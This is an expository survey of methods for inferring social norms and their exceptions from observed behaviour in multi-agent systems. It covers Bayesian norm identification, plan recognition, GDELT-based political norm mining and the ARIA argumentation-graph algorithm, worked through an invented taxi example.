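Mahmoud and his co-authors wanted an agent to detect norms even if nobody enforces them. In *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems* (2012), they describe a visitor agent that enters a community and uses whatever sources are available: the system's log file, its interactions with the local agents, and its observations of them. The program puts the data into a common format, filters them, and identifies the "strength" of each norm, as *The Semantics of Norms Mining in Multi-agent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2012) calls it. Strong patterns become potential norms. Alcaraz and colleagues class the resulting algorithm as frequency-based and report that its developers tested a later version in a simulated lift.

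The method can detect norms that nobody enforces, which the Savarimuthu algorithms would miss. But a frequency count by itself measures only a descriptive norm, and with few people to observe, one person's habits can look like a group rule.

### Prohibitions that nobody breaks

If every driver in the invented city had obeyed the norm, the 15 stops without an emergency vehicle would not have happened, and the rule "no emergency vehicle → no stop" would have a confidence of 100%. But so would a rule against anything else drivers never did, such as "no emergency vehicle → no reversing" if nobody happened to reverse. Frequency alone therefore can't identify the real prohibition.

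Sanctions don't help either, because there are no violations to punish. The park agent would have no episodes to analyse, and so no candidate norms to ask its neighbours about. It would even delete a prohibition it had already learned. Savarimuthu and colleagues recognise that sanctions may stop because everyone has accepted the norm. An agent that deletes the norm at that point may break it, receive a sanction and learn it again. Relearning a norm this way would be a minor nuisance in a park but dangerous for a taxi in traffic.

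According to Alcaraz and colleagues, most methods for this situation assume that rarer acts are more likely to be forbidden. This can go wrong in the original taxi logs, where drivers stopped for an emergency vehicle in 45 of the 1,000 moments. A method that flags anything below 5% would flag these stops, even though the exception permits them. It would also flag the other 15 stops, without distinguishing between the two kinds. Dividing by the number of opportunities solves this, since 45 out of 50 is common and 15 out of 950 is rare. But this works only if the logs include missed opportunities, and the reviewers note that many acts in large environments are rare because they are irrelevant.

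A better remedy is to look for expected actions that people don't take. Some methods use a model of people's plans, which specifies their goals and the steps that would achieve them. If people consistently avoid a step that would help them, a prohibition may be the reason. For example, a taxi driver who wants to pick up a waiting customer would save time by stopping beside her, yet drivers kept going in 935 of the 950 moments without an emergency vehicle. This pattern could still suggest a prohibition if they had kept going every time.

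This method has two weaknesses. The drivers may have kept going for another reason, such as fear of being hit from behind. And someone has to write the model of what drivers want. If that model wrongly assumes that drivers are always in a hurry, the method will infer prohibitions that don't exist.

An agent could also test a suspected prohibition by breaking it. Alcaraz and colleagues recommend finding candidate norms by observation and interacting only to resolve the doubtful ones, which would limit violations. But the agent learns nothing from such a test if nobody reacts. Where people write about their rules, a phrase such as "you must not" is more direct evidence than any count of actions.

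The reviewers conclude that behaviour alone can't settle whether an unenforced prohibition exists, and that it is best to combine several weak signals. This requires a way to weigh them, for instance by comparing how likely 935 omissions would be with a prohibition and without one. Bayesian methods make that comparison explicitly.

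## How does one test whether a norm explains what people do?

A pattern in the records supports a norm only if the pattern would be less likely without it. Bayesian methods therefore compare how probable the observed behaviour is if the norm exists with how probable it is if there is no norm. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, then gives a revised opinion of the norm:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | norm) ÷ P(data | no norm)

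The prior odds express how plausible the norm seemed before the data came in. The fraction that multiplies them is the likelihood ratio, which favours the norm if it is above 1 and counts against it if it is below 1.

For the invented taxi company, take ten moments with no emergency vehicle in sight. Drivers drove on in nine of them and stopped in one. Suppose that drivers without a norm would stop half the time, and that drivers under a prohibition would still stop 10% of the time, since people break rules. If the ten moments are independent, the calculation is:

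| Invented data | Drive on | Stop | Nine drives on and one stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 |
| No norm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 0.2 | about 40 |

The data favour the prohibition by about 40 to 1. If the company began with prior odds of 1 to 20, it should now put the odds at about 2 to 1, a probability of about two thirds.

Each driver who keeps going multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 1.8, and the one who stops divides them by 5. A violation weakens the case for the norm but does not rule it out. Ten drivers who all kept going would have multiplied the odds by about 357, so a prohibition that nobody breaks can gain support without any sanctions.

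The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is what drivers would do without the norm. If they would stop only 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the posterior odds are about 1 to 14. At 10%, both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the ratio is 1 and no amount of such data can change the odds. The company can't read the baseline from its logs, because the drivers in them may already be following the norm. Researchers have tried to get it from people's plans, the general statistics of events, and assumptions about what people want.

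### Plans as the baseline

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) uses agents' plans, which are routes from a start to a destination through a network of linked points. The observer knows which routes exist and where each agent is heading. A candidate norm might forbid agents from ever visiting a point, or require an agent that reaches one point to go to another next. The program evaluates every norm that its small language can express.

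Because the program uses odds, it doesn't need a complete list of rival explanations. Ordinary probabilities would require a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and norms don't form such a set. For example, if the only ways from a to d lead through b or c, a ban on going from a to b has the same effect on anyone making that trip as a duty to go from a to c. The program can compare each of these norms with "no norms", but on such trips their odds rise and fall together, so the data don't show which of the two the community holds.

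In the model, an agent lists the routes to its goal and decides whether to comply. If it complies, it picks at random from the routes that break no norm. Otherwise, it picks at random from all of them. Suppose the invented taxi has four equally good routes to an address, two of which use a street that a candidate norm bans. With a compliance rate of 99%, the probability that it takes a particular lawful route is 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/4, or just under 50%, compared with 25% if there is no norm. Each lawful trip therefore nearly doubles the odds that the norm exists. The probability that it takes a particular route along the banned street is 0.25% under the norm and 25% without it. One such trip divides the odds by 100, and it takes about seven lawful trips to restore them. If none of the four routes used the street, the trip would provide no evidence about the ban.

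Sanctions provide separate evidence. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues assumed that others notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, and that 1% of steps attract a punishment for an unrelated reason. With these figures, a sanction after a step that would break the candidate norm multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and the absence of one divides them by about 50. The park agent described earlier continued to suspect that eating was forbidden because it discarded episodes without a sanction. Under this test, every visitor who ate without hearing a complaint would count heavily against a ban on eating.

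The researchers tested the method on a random network of 35 points with seven norms. A newcomer watched a number of trips, adopted the norms with the highest odds, and then planned trips of its own. Precision is the share of its own trips that obeyed the true norms, and recall is the share of lawful routes that it still used. They compared the method with the sanction-based mining of Savarimuthu and colleagues and with a method based on plan recognition, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. After 20 observed trips, the precision and recall were:

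| Chance that an observed agent ignores the norms | Bayesian | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian method worked even when the observed agents ignored the norms altogether, presumably because sanctions still revealed them. Cranefield and colleagues say the zeros arose because the other methods inferred many more norms and so rejected nearly every lawful route. Their figures support this for plan recognition, which inferred 25 to 30 norms, but not for sanction mining, which generally inferred fewer than the Bayesian agent's 18.

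The test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated agents chose their routes by the rule the method assumes, and the true norms were written in the language the method uses to express norms. The researchers acknowledge the second advantage, but argue that the comparison is fair because they judged the newcomer's trips rather than the exact norms it inferred. Even with these advantages, at least a third of the newcomer's trips were still unlawful after 20 observations in most settings, which would be far too many for a taxi. The value of sanctions is also unclear. The paper concludes that they substantially improve recall, but in the experiment with 30% violations they improved precision and reduced recall.

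The plan recognition method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020, first presented at a workshop in 2013) works by elimination and uses no probabilities. In one example, people travelling from Aberdeen to Paris are forbidden to pass through London. An observer identifies a traveller's goal from her actions and generates all the other plans that would have achieved it. Anything she did might be obligatory but can't be forbidden, and anything that appears only in the other plans might be forbidden. After many trips, the only possible obligations left are things that every traveller did, and the only possible prohibitions left are things that none of them did.

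A single trip through London would permanently eliminate the true prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose counting the cases for and against each candidate norm and keeping those whose ratio exceeds a threshold. They give no numerical evaluation, but they mention an unpublished trial on a simulated road network. In that trial, a simpler version found the norms when every driver complied, but it also produced many false obligations when given only a few trips. They also recognise that travellers may avoid a route simply because of its cost.

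### A test on real events

Outside a simulation, nobody has a list of everyone's plans, so Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, used a statistical model of which events tend to follow which. GDELT is a database of world events that programs extract from news reports. The researchers used events between governments from June 2018 to June 2019, in 20 broad categories such as consulting, threatening and providing aid. They linked events that appeared in the same news source into 513,906 sequences, each involving two countries.

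The baseline was a sequence memoizer, a model that predicts the next event from all the events before it. Each of the 1,640 candidate norms required or prohibited one type of event, either unconditionally or only after a particular type of event had occurred. The researchers counted disapproving, rejecting and reducing relations as sanctions. For each candidate, they estimated from the data how often countries complied and how often they sanctioned violations. They then calculated how probable the sequences were with the norm and without any norm.

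The data favoured 173 of the candidates over the absence of norms. Of these, 154 were conditional obligations, 16 were conditional prohibitions and three were unconditional obligations. Four of the top six were:

| Candidate norm | Times it applied | Compliance | Violations sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries must consult each other | 513,906 | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| If one country consults, the other must consult in return | 232,767 | 49.7% | 1.9% |
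| Both countries must express an intent to cooperate | 513,906 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| A country that consults must then express an intent to cooperate | 232,767 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Adding the top norm to the model raised the log probability of the data by about 75,355. To check whether this could be due to chance, Murali and colleagues used the baseline memoizer to generate 58 artificial datasets of the same size, with no norm in them. In all 58, adding the norm made the fit worse. The norm was also the best of 1,640 candidates on the same data, which exaggerates its advantage, but the gain is much too large for this selection to be the main reason. The real sequences therefore contain some structure that the memoizer missed.

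It is less clear that the structure is a norm. An obligation that countries break 98% of the time is strange, and such candidates could do well partly because the researchers took each compliance rate from the data. In the taxi example, that would mean setting the rate of stopping under the prohibition to the rate in the logs. The norm model also treats sequences that contain the required event separately from those that don't. If some pairs of governments talk to each other and others don't, this separation would improve the fit even if no government felt obliged to consult.

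The candidate norms also overlap. Countries fulfilled the first and second norms in the table the same number of times, 115,633, because both amount to two countries consulting each other. A meeting between two governments is a consultation by both, so if the database records it once for each side, the pattern would appear without any norm. A consultation may also be missing from the database because no journalist reported it.

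Murali and colleagues discuss the difference between normal and normative behaviour. They take the presence of sanctions as a reason to think these norms are real, and leave validation to social scientists. But governments disapprove of one another for many reasons. Disapproval would be evidence of a norm only if it were more common after a missing consultation than after one that took place, and the published figures don't show whether it is.

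### Norms as departures from self-interest

If an observer knows what people want, seeing them pass up a reward can be evidence that they are following a norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) develops this idea in a simulated Markov game, a model in which several agents, each with its own reward, act in and change a shared environment. In the simulation, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Some areas are marked as one agent's territory, and some agents have the role of cleaner or farmer.

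Each norm is a rule in a simple formal language. A prohibition specifies a type of action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps.

To judge a candidate norm, the learner works out how valuable each action would be to another agent if the norm held. This value is the Q described earlier, reduced by a cost for violations. The learner then assumes that better actions are more likely, according to the formula

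P(action) ∝ exp(Q)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An agent that walks around ripe apples on a neighbour's land is passing up a reward, which is unlikely unless a norm forbids taking them. If there are no apples nearby, the values hardly differ with and without the norm, and the observation provides little evidence.

The learner also assumes that everyone follows the same norms and knows them for certain. This isn't true when others in the group are still learning, but it lets the learner combine evidence from all of them without modelling what each one believes.

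In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within a 300-step episode. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, methods that learn habits from rewards and sanctions need millions of steps. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such duty. Its average confidence in that norm was 0.4 at the end.

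The learner also inferred many norms that didn't exist. A quarter of the way through the episode, it had found 25% of the true norms, and 47% of the norms it had inferred were true. By the end it had found 83% of the true norms, but only 32% of those it had inferred were true, so roughly nine of about 13 were false. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the learner's inferred norms were true at the end.

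Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons for this. The learner sometimes treated a feature of the environment as a norm. For instance, it inferred that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, but the river never got that dirty because agents kept cleaning it. The learner also accepted overlapping norms. Evidence that cleaners must act when 30% of the river is dirty also seems to support a rule that sets the limit at 40%. Once one norm accounts for the behaviour, that behaviour should count less as evidence for similar norms, which statisticians call explaining away. But the learner evaluated each norm as if it were the only one, to avoid considering every possible combination. The methods of Cranefield and colleagues and of Murali and colleagues also consider one norm at a time.

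Other experiments replaced experienced agents with newcomers as they died. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. Fewer agents practised the obligations, because they applied only to certain roles. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left others with less evidence that it existed.

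Three learners that started with no established norms still converged on shared ones. Each tried out possible norms, and the others took its behaviour as evidence of norms. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. A learner that assumes there are norms to find can therefore help to create them, so its findings are poor evidence of which norms a community already had.

### Which norms to consider, and how sure to be

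All these methods need a list of candidate norms, but *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) describes a way to do without one. A grammar generates norms from smaller parts, and each step has a probability, so a norm that needs more steps has a lower prior. The algorithm begins with a random norm and repeatedly proposes replacing part of it. It tends to accept changes that make the norm more probable, given both the prior and the data, but sometimes accepts others. After a long enough run, the share of time it has spent on each norm approximates that norm's posterior probability.

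In the paper's test, a simulated robot arm moves coloured blocks between three zones under a norm that restricts where they can go. The grammar can add a permission as an exception to an obligation or a prohibition. In one example, the norm obliges the robot to put certain blue triangles in one zone and permits it to put green triangles in another. The permission is unnecessary because the obligation never applied to green triangles. The norm predicts the same behaviour without it, and the shorter version is more probable because its prior is higher. The paper reports that the search found the norm behind the simulated behaviour, but it assumes that the observer knows how often the robot breaks the norm, which is seldom known in practice.

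The odds an observer gives a norm don't show how much evidence the observer has. Someone who has never visited a library and someone who has seen equally strong evidence for and against a ban on talking there may both give the ban even odds. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) represents norms with deontic logic and Dempster–Shafer theory, which expresses confidence as an interval. The lower end is how far the evidence supports a claim, and the upper end is how far the evidence leaves it possible. The observer who has never visited a library would have an interval of 0 to 1, while the one with conflicting evidence might have 0.45 to 0.55. An agent could treat a wide interval as a reason to keep watching, or to ask someone, before it acts. The paper also ties norms to contexts, so evidence that people whisper in libraries need not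 affect what a robot does in a canteen.

### Inferring constraints from a known reward

Inverse constraint learning also relies on rewards that people pass up. The learner is given the reward and examples of experts respecting hidden constraints, and it infers those constraints by working out which rewarding actions the experts avoided. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Scobee and Sastry (2019) and Malik and colleagues (2021) for this approach in their description of *NormGym*, a benchmark for learning unfamiliar norms.

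Suppose that, without a constraint, a share m of journeys would break it. If the constraint is absolute, those journeys can't happen, and each of the others becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. After n journeys with no violation, the likelihood ratio is therefore

1 ÷ (1 − m)ⁿ

If half of all invented taxi journeys would include a stop on the road without a ban, ten journeys with no stop favour a ban by 1,024 to 1. If only 1% would include one, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1. The method therefore favours constraints on actions that people had good reason to take but never took. But a single violation reduces the ratio to zero. Because the taxi logs contain 15 unexplained stops, the company would have to allow for some violations, as Cranefield and colleagues do.

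The share m depends on the reward, which the method assumes is known. Under the formula that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use, a driver who values stopping and driving on equally will stop half the time, and the ten moments at the start of this section then favour the prohibition by 40 to 1. If the risk of being hit from behind makes stopping 2.2 units worse than driving on, she will stop only about 10% of the time, and the same ten moments provide no evidence.

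A ban on stopping and a low reward for stopping can lead to the same behaviour, so learning the reward from the same journeys may not tell them apart. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the similar problem of separating what agents want for themselves from their concern for others. In their model, an agent's total reward is its own reward plus its level of altruism times the average reward of the others.

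Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing a single group leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous, even if the observer knows how altruistic each agent is. For example, adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it away when the agent leaves would not change the agent's behaviour. The ambiguity largely disappears if the observer sees each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough, and the observer can then recover each agent's own reward up to a constant. Villin and Dimitrakakis also found that designing altruistic behaviour from estimates that mix agents' own rewards with their altruism can produce agents that work against others.

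Their results concern altruism, but they suggest a way for the taxi company to estimate its baseline. It could observe the same drivers in a second city with similar traffic and no rule against stopping. If the drivers often stopped there to pick up customers, the risk of being hit from behind could not fully explain why they drove past customers in their home city.

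## How can the exceptions to a norm be learned from decisions?

If the invented taxi company watched the same drivers in a second city, it might become convinced that they follow a prohibition on stopping, but it would not learn the exceptions. π-NoCCHIO, the architecture that trains an agent on the verdicts of a debate between stakeholder models, needs this information as an argumentation graph. Alcaraz proposes building the users' graphs in two steps. The designer first finds the norms with a norm mining method, then uses ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) to learn each norm's exceptions from records of decisions.

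### Choosing a method to find the norm

Alcaraz leaves the choice of mining method to the designer but offers some criteria, the most important being what data the designer can collect. Methods that search for patterns suit structured records such as logs, and methods that process language suit free text. He advises against methods that question other agents or experiment among them, because they fit badly with a system that builds its user models from data collected beforehand. Methods that reason from the data may help when the designer wants to derive a general norm from many local habits, or a specific norm from a very broad one such as "do not cause harm".

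The designer should also ask whether the people in the data have many personal norms. Alcaraz expects they will, since the users are mostly human, so a method that can't separate personal norms from group norms may be unsuitable.

Other researchers value methods that resolve conflicts between norms and follow changes in them, but both features matter less here. π-NoCCHIO resolves the conflicts later, and Alcaraz argues that the method doesn't have to follow changes because the designer runs it only once. The norms could still change while the company collects its data, though. If the invented city had introduced its ban halfway through the period the logs cover, the company would be mining data produced under two sets of rules.

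By these criteria, the taxi company cannot use the park algorithm described earlier, because it needs sanctions to analyse and a neighbour to question. The company could still use association rules or Bayesian tests, but to spot personal norms it would need to know who drove on each journey.

The choice matters because ARIA doesn't check whether the norm it receives is real. Mining methods can return many false norms, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did. If ARIA were given a false norm, such as a ban on driving past the station on Tuesdays, it would still look for the conditions under which drivers pass the station on Tuesdays, and the designer would mistake those conditions for exceptions.

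### From decisions to a graph

*An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* (Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc, 2025) introduced ARIA to explain the decisions of programs whose inner workings are hard to inspect. For example, someone might want to know why a self-driving car braked. ARIA starts from a table whose rows each describe a situation and record whether the program took one particular action. It then builds a graph that predicts the action from the situation.

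Other algorithms do the same with a list of if–then rules. Alcaraz and colleagues prefer a graph because it shows how the facts bear on each other. For example, the rule that a person stays dry if it isn't raining or if she has an umbrella doesn't show that the umbrella is irrelevant in dry weather. In a graph, "it is raining" attacks "she stays dry", and "she has an umbrella" attacks "it is raining", so the umbrella counts only when it rains. Exceptions to norms have this structure too, since a reason to break a norm matters only if the norm would otherwise apply.

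Most nodes in the graph are arguments that pair an attribute with one of its values, such as "emergency vehicle = yes". ARIA cuts numerical attributes into intervals, so that a speed might become "30 to 40 kph". There are also two special nodes:

- The target, written τ, stands for the action that ARIA is trying to predict.
- The node λ stands for no fact at all. It is a standing objection to the target, and it can attack nothing else.

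An ordinary argumentation graph contains only attacks, so a reason can support the target only by attacking something that attacks it. The node λ is included as an attacker of the target that such reasons can attack.

The finished graph covers every situation, and Alcaraz calls it the universal graph. To predict what happens in one situation, the program removes every argument whose value doesn't match the facts and keeps τ and λ. The result is called the contextual graph. The program then computes its grounded extension, the cautious set of accepted arguments described earlier. If τ is in the extension, the program predicts that the action takes place; otherwise, it predicts that it doesn't. Alcaraz chose the grounded extension because every graph has exactly one and a computer can find it quickly, which matters in a search that evaluates many graphs.

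### Adding one attack at a time

ARIA begins with a graph that contains only the target. At each step it takes the most promising graph so far and tries every graph that differs from it by a single attack. It gives each graph x a score, which it tries to make as small as possible:

h(x) = wrong predictions on the training data + attacks in x ÷ (number of possible arguments)²

The second term is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors ranks above one with more. If two graphs have the same number of errors, the simpler one, with fewer attacks, ranks higher.

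An argument isn't allowed to attack itself or an argument that already attacks it, and the target isn't allowed to attack anything. Two values of the same attribute can't attack each other, because they never occur together. Each new attacker must also have a path of attacks leading to the target, which keeps the graph connected.

The invented taxi logs have one attribute with two values. With τ and λ that makes four possible arguments, so each attack adds 1/16 to the score. With "stop" as the target, some of the possible graphs are:

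| Graph (invented data) | Errors | Attacks | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 940 | 0 | 940 |
| "Emergency vehicle" attacks "stop" | 980 | 1 | 980.06 |
| "No emergency vehicle" attacks "stop" | 20 | 1 | 20.06 |
| Both attack "stop" | 60 | 2 | 60.13 |
| λ attacks "stop", and "emergency vehicle" attacks λ | 20 | 2 | 20.13 |

Nothing attacks the target in the starting graph, so it predicts a stop at all 1,000 moments and is wrong about the 940 when the driver kept going. Adding an attack from "no emergency vehicle" changes the prediction to "no stop" at the 950 moments when no emergency vehicle was approaching. This leaves 20 errors, made up of the 15 unexplained stops and the five emergencies in which the driver didn't stop. The rules permit this attack, and no other graph can make fewer errors, because a graph must make the same prediction whenever the facts are the same, and the only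 recorded fact is whether an emergency vehicle was approaching.

The last graph in the table is less clearly allowed under the search rules. Alcaraz's description of the search lists λ among the nodes that may not attack, although λ's only purpose is to attack the target. Presumably the program handles that attack separately. If the attack were present from the start, the first graph would predict that nobody ever stops and make 60 errors instead of 940, but the search would still end at 20 errors.

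In either case, the result isn't yet in the form π-NoCCHIO needs. In the thesis's hand-written taxi graphs, the node under debate is the norm F(stop | on_road), which the exceptions attack, whereas ARIA's target is an action. The chapter on ARIA doesn't work through the conversion, but the company could get close by choosing "keep driving" as the target, since that is how a driver complies with the norm. This target alone is wrong about the 60 stops, and adding an attack from "emergency vehicle" reduces the errors to the same 20. Reading "keep driving" as the prohibition on stopping then gives the graph an expert would have drawn, in which the emergency defeats the norm.

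ARIA can also find an exception to an exception. Suppose the company adds a second attribute, "barrier", to its invented logs. A solid barrier stood between the taxi and the emergency vehicle in all five emergencies in which the driver kept going, but in none of the other 45. An attack from "barrier" on "emergency vehicle" corrects those five errors and leaves 15 errors. The resulting graph has the same structure as the hand-written one from the beginning, in which the barrier reinstated the prohibition.

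### What the score rewards

Association rule mining discarded the exception for emergency vehicles when the analyst set the minimum support too high. ARIA has no such minimum, and one corrected error is enough to justify an attack. This protects rare exceptions, but ARIA can also learn false exceptions from coincidences. If one of the 15 unexplained stops happened to be the only moment in the logs with six passengers on board, making "six passengers" an exception to the ban would correct one error, which is enough for ARIA to add it.

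The score also works against permissions that people seldom use. Suppose drivers had stopped in only 20 of the 50 emergencies. The graph would be wrong about those 20 drivers without the exception and about the other 30 with it, so ARIA would leave the exception out. But people don't have to use a permission. ARIA finds the conditions under which most people depart from a norm, which can differ from the conditions under which they are allowed to depart from it.

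The search may also miss the best graph. A* search guarantees the best result only if it never overestimates the remaining cost. ARIA uses the number of errors as that estimate, which is far greater than the tiny cost of the attacks that might remove them. ARIA also abandons a line of search when a new attack has no effect on the correctness of the predictions. If 25 of the 50 emergencies had involved a barrier and drivers had stopped in exactly the other 25, letting "emergency vehicle" attack "keep driving" would correct 25 errors and create 25 new ones. If ARIA checks only the total number of errors, it might abandon this line one step before adding the barrier would have explained the data.

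### Negative arguments and support

The basic version can't express every condition. Suppose the target should hold if exactly one of two facts, a and b, is true, and the only available arguments are A ("a is true") and B ("b is true"). Each of them has to defeat λ when it is alone, but then at least one of them will still defeat λ when both are present. A variant called n-ARIA adds negative arguments, which appear in the contextual graph when a fact is missing. With C for "a is missing" and D for "b is missing", a graph can contain these attacks:

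- λ attacks the target.
- A and C attack λ.
- B attacks A, and D attacks C.

If only a is true, A defeats λ and the target is in. If only b is true, C defeats λ and the target is also in. If both are true, B defeats A, and if neither is true, D defeats C. In both of these cases λ is undefeated and the target is out. Alcaraz and colleagues give this graph with one more attack, from C on B, which isn't needed. The version in the thesis omits two of the necessary attacks and gives the wrong answer when only b is true.

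Alcaraz and colleagues found that n-ARIA, which adds negative arguments to the search, usually took more than three times as long as ARIA without clearly improving the predictions, and they recommend against using it. They suspect that ordinary datasets already have enough attributes and values to express most conditions. In the taxi logs, for example, "no emergency vehicle" is already a value.

Another variant, the bipolar version, lets arguments support each other as well as attack. The program accepts an argument if all its attackers are out or if at least one accepted argument supports it. A single accepted supporter therefore protects an argument from any number of attackers. If "emergency vehicle" were accepted and supported "stop" in the taxi company's graph, an attack on "stop" from "barrier" would have no effect. "Barrier" would have to attack "emergency vehicle" instead. The bipolar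 version is even slower, and Alcaraz reports that it sometimes took three times as long as n-ARIA.

### How well the graphs predict

Alcaraz tested the three versions on six public datasets and compared them with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two classes. In each of ten runs, the programs learned from 70% of the data and he measured their accuracy on the other 30%. ARIA had 100 iterations to find a graph. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, and the two rows of averages use ARIA's result where n-ARIA has none.

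| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |
| Average | 89.5 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| Average without heart disease | 95.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 95.5 |

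ARIA's average is two points above the baseline's, but the lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. On the other five datasets the baseline is two points ahead. The first ARIA paper has the same pattern with a different baseline, the decision tree program C4.5. ARIA beat C4.5 by about one point on voting and on breast cancer, and by 18 points on heart disease, where C4.5 reached only 60.9%. The way the experimenters prepared the heart disease data may explain why two quite different classifiers did so badly on it, and Alcaraz doesn't report tuning the support vector machine. He calls the results "competitive", which seems fair for the other datasets.

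The differences between the versions of ARIA are too small to rank them. The bipolar version's heart disease result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Alcaraz attributes its low average there mainly to overfitting, meaning that the graph picks up accidents of the training data. He saw test accuracy fall after a certain number of iterations. One would expect overfitting from a score that accepts any attack that corrects a single error.

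ARIA's graphs are small, which helps if people are supposed to read them. Alcaraz and colleagues report about 10 attacks for voting, 10 for breast cancer and 25 for heart disease. They say that most rule-learning programs produce more than a hundred rules on data like the heart disease dataset. ARIA's search took at most three minutes per dataset.

None of the six datasets contains a norm, and most don't contain decisions. The programs had to predict a politician's party from their votes, a diagnosis from medical measurements, or the species of a flower from its dimensions. The results show that ARIA can learn to classify, which is necessary for learning exceptions. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether it has learned them. In the taxi logs, a graph that predicts that nobody stops is right 94% of the time, and adding the exception for emergency vehicles raises this to 98%. If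 emergencies were fifty times rarer, leaving out the exception would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A better test would count how many known exceptions ARIA recovers and how many false ones it adds, as the simulations of norm mining did for norms.

### Learning from a blackjack player

Alcaraz and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to how ARIA is meant to work. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to play blackjack, in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. They recorded the action the agent would take in each of 600 situations, and described each situation by the two totals, whether each side had an ace, and a few comparisons. The target was "stand", which means taking no more cards.

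According to the resulting graph, the agent generally stands on 17 or more. With 16, it takes another card if the dealer has 7, 8 or 10. The graph has no argument for a dealer with 9, and Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that the data may not have covered this case. A user who relied on the graph alone would think that the agent treats a 9 differently from an 8 and a 10. Any exception that depends on a rare situation could be missed in the same way, and in this example only someone who already knew the game would notice the gap.

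According to the graph, the agent also always takes a card when it holds an ace. The researchers explain this by the fact that an ace can count as 1, so another card can't push the total over 21. But a player with an ace and a nine already has 20, and taking another card is a bad idea even though it is safe. If the graph is right, the agent follows a bad rule and ARIA has reproduced it accurately, which is useful for explaining how an agent behaves but not for working out how it ought to behave.

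The first paper evaluates this graph by inspection and doesn't report how often it matched the agent's choices. It also treats noise in the data as a minor problem, because a trained program usually makes the same decision in the same situation. People are less consistent, and Alcaraz acknowledges in his thesis that real behavioural data are noisy and that one dataset may mix groups with different views of the same norm. ARIA cannot detect such groups.

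### The Moral Machine cases

The only test on human moral choices uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about accidents with self-driving cars. Each participant chooses between two outcomes, both of which harm somebody. The outcomes differ in how many people, children or animals they harm and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Alcaraz prepared a set of 200 cases with five attributes. Three record whether the second outcome harms more, fewer or the same number of persons, children and animals compared with the first. The other two record whether the individuals saved by each outcome were crossing legally, illegally, or in a place where legality doesn't apply. Five attributes with three values each give 15 arguments, and τ and λ bring the total to 17. The target is that the participant chose the first outcome.

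The basic and bipolar versions both predicted 98.4% of the test choices correctly. If Alcaraz held back 30% of the cases, as in the other tests, that is about one mistake in 60. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 92%. He gives no baseline for this dataset, so we don't know how well a simple rule such as always saving the pedestrians who crossed legally would have done. The figure is also very high for human choices on a moral question. No program could reach it unless participants who faced the same facts nearly always chose alike. Alcaraz doesn't say how many people made the 200 choices or how he selected those choices from the original data, where answers differ between groups of participants.

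Alcaraz also uses existing procedures from argumentation theory to produce explanations from the graphs. If the program accepts the target, the explanation consists of the arguments that defend it, directly or through other arguments. If it rejects the target, the explanation consists of the attackers that no accepted argument defeats. He works through two cases.

In the first case, one outcome saves two people who were crossing legally and the other saves five who were crossing illegally. Both graphs predict that the participant saves the two. The basic version's explanation is that the two were crossing legally and that the outcomes don't differ in the number of children. Alcaraz takes this to mean that legality outweighed the greater number of deaths, and that there was no difference in the number of children to change the decision. The bipolar version's explanation includes only the legal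 crossing, because nothing in its graph can override it.

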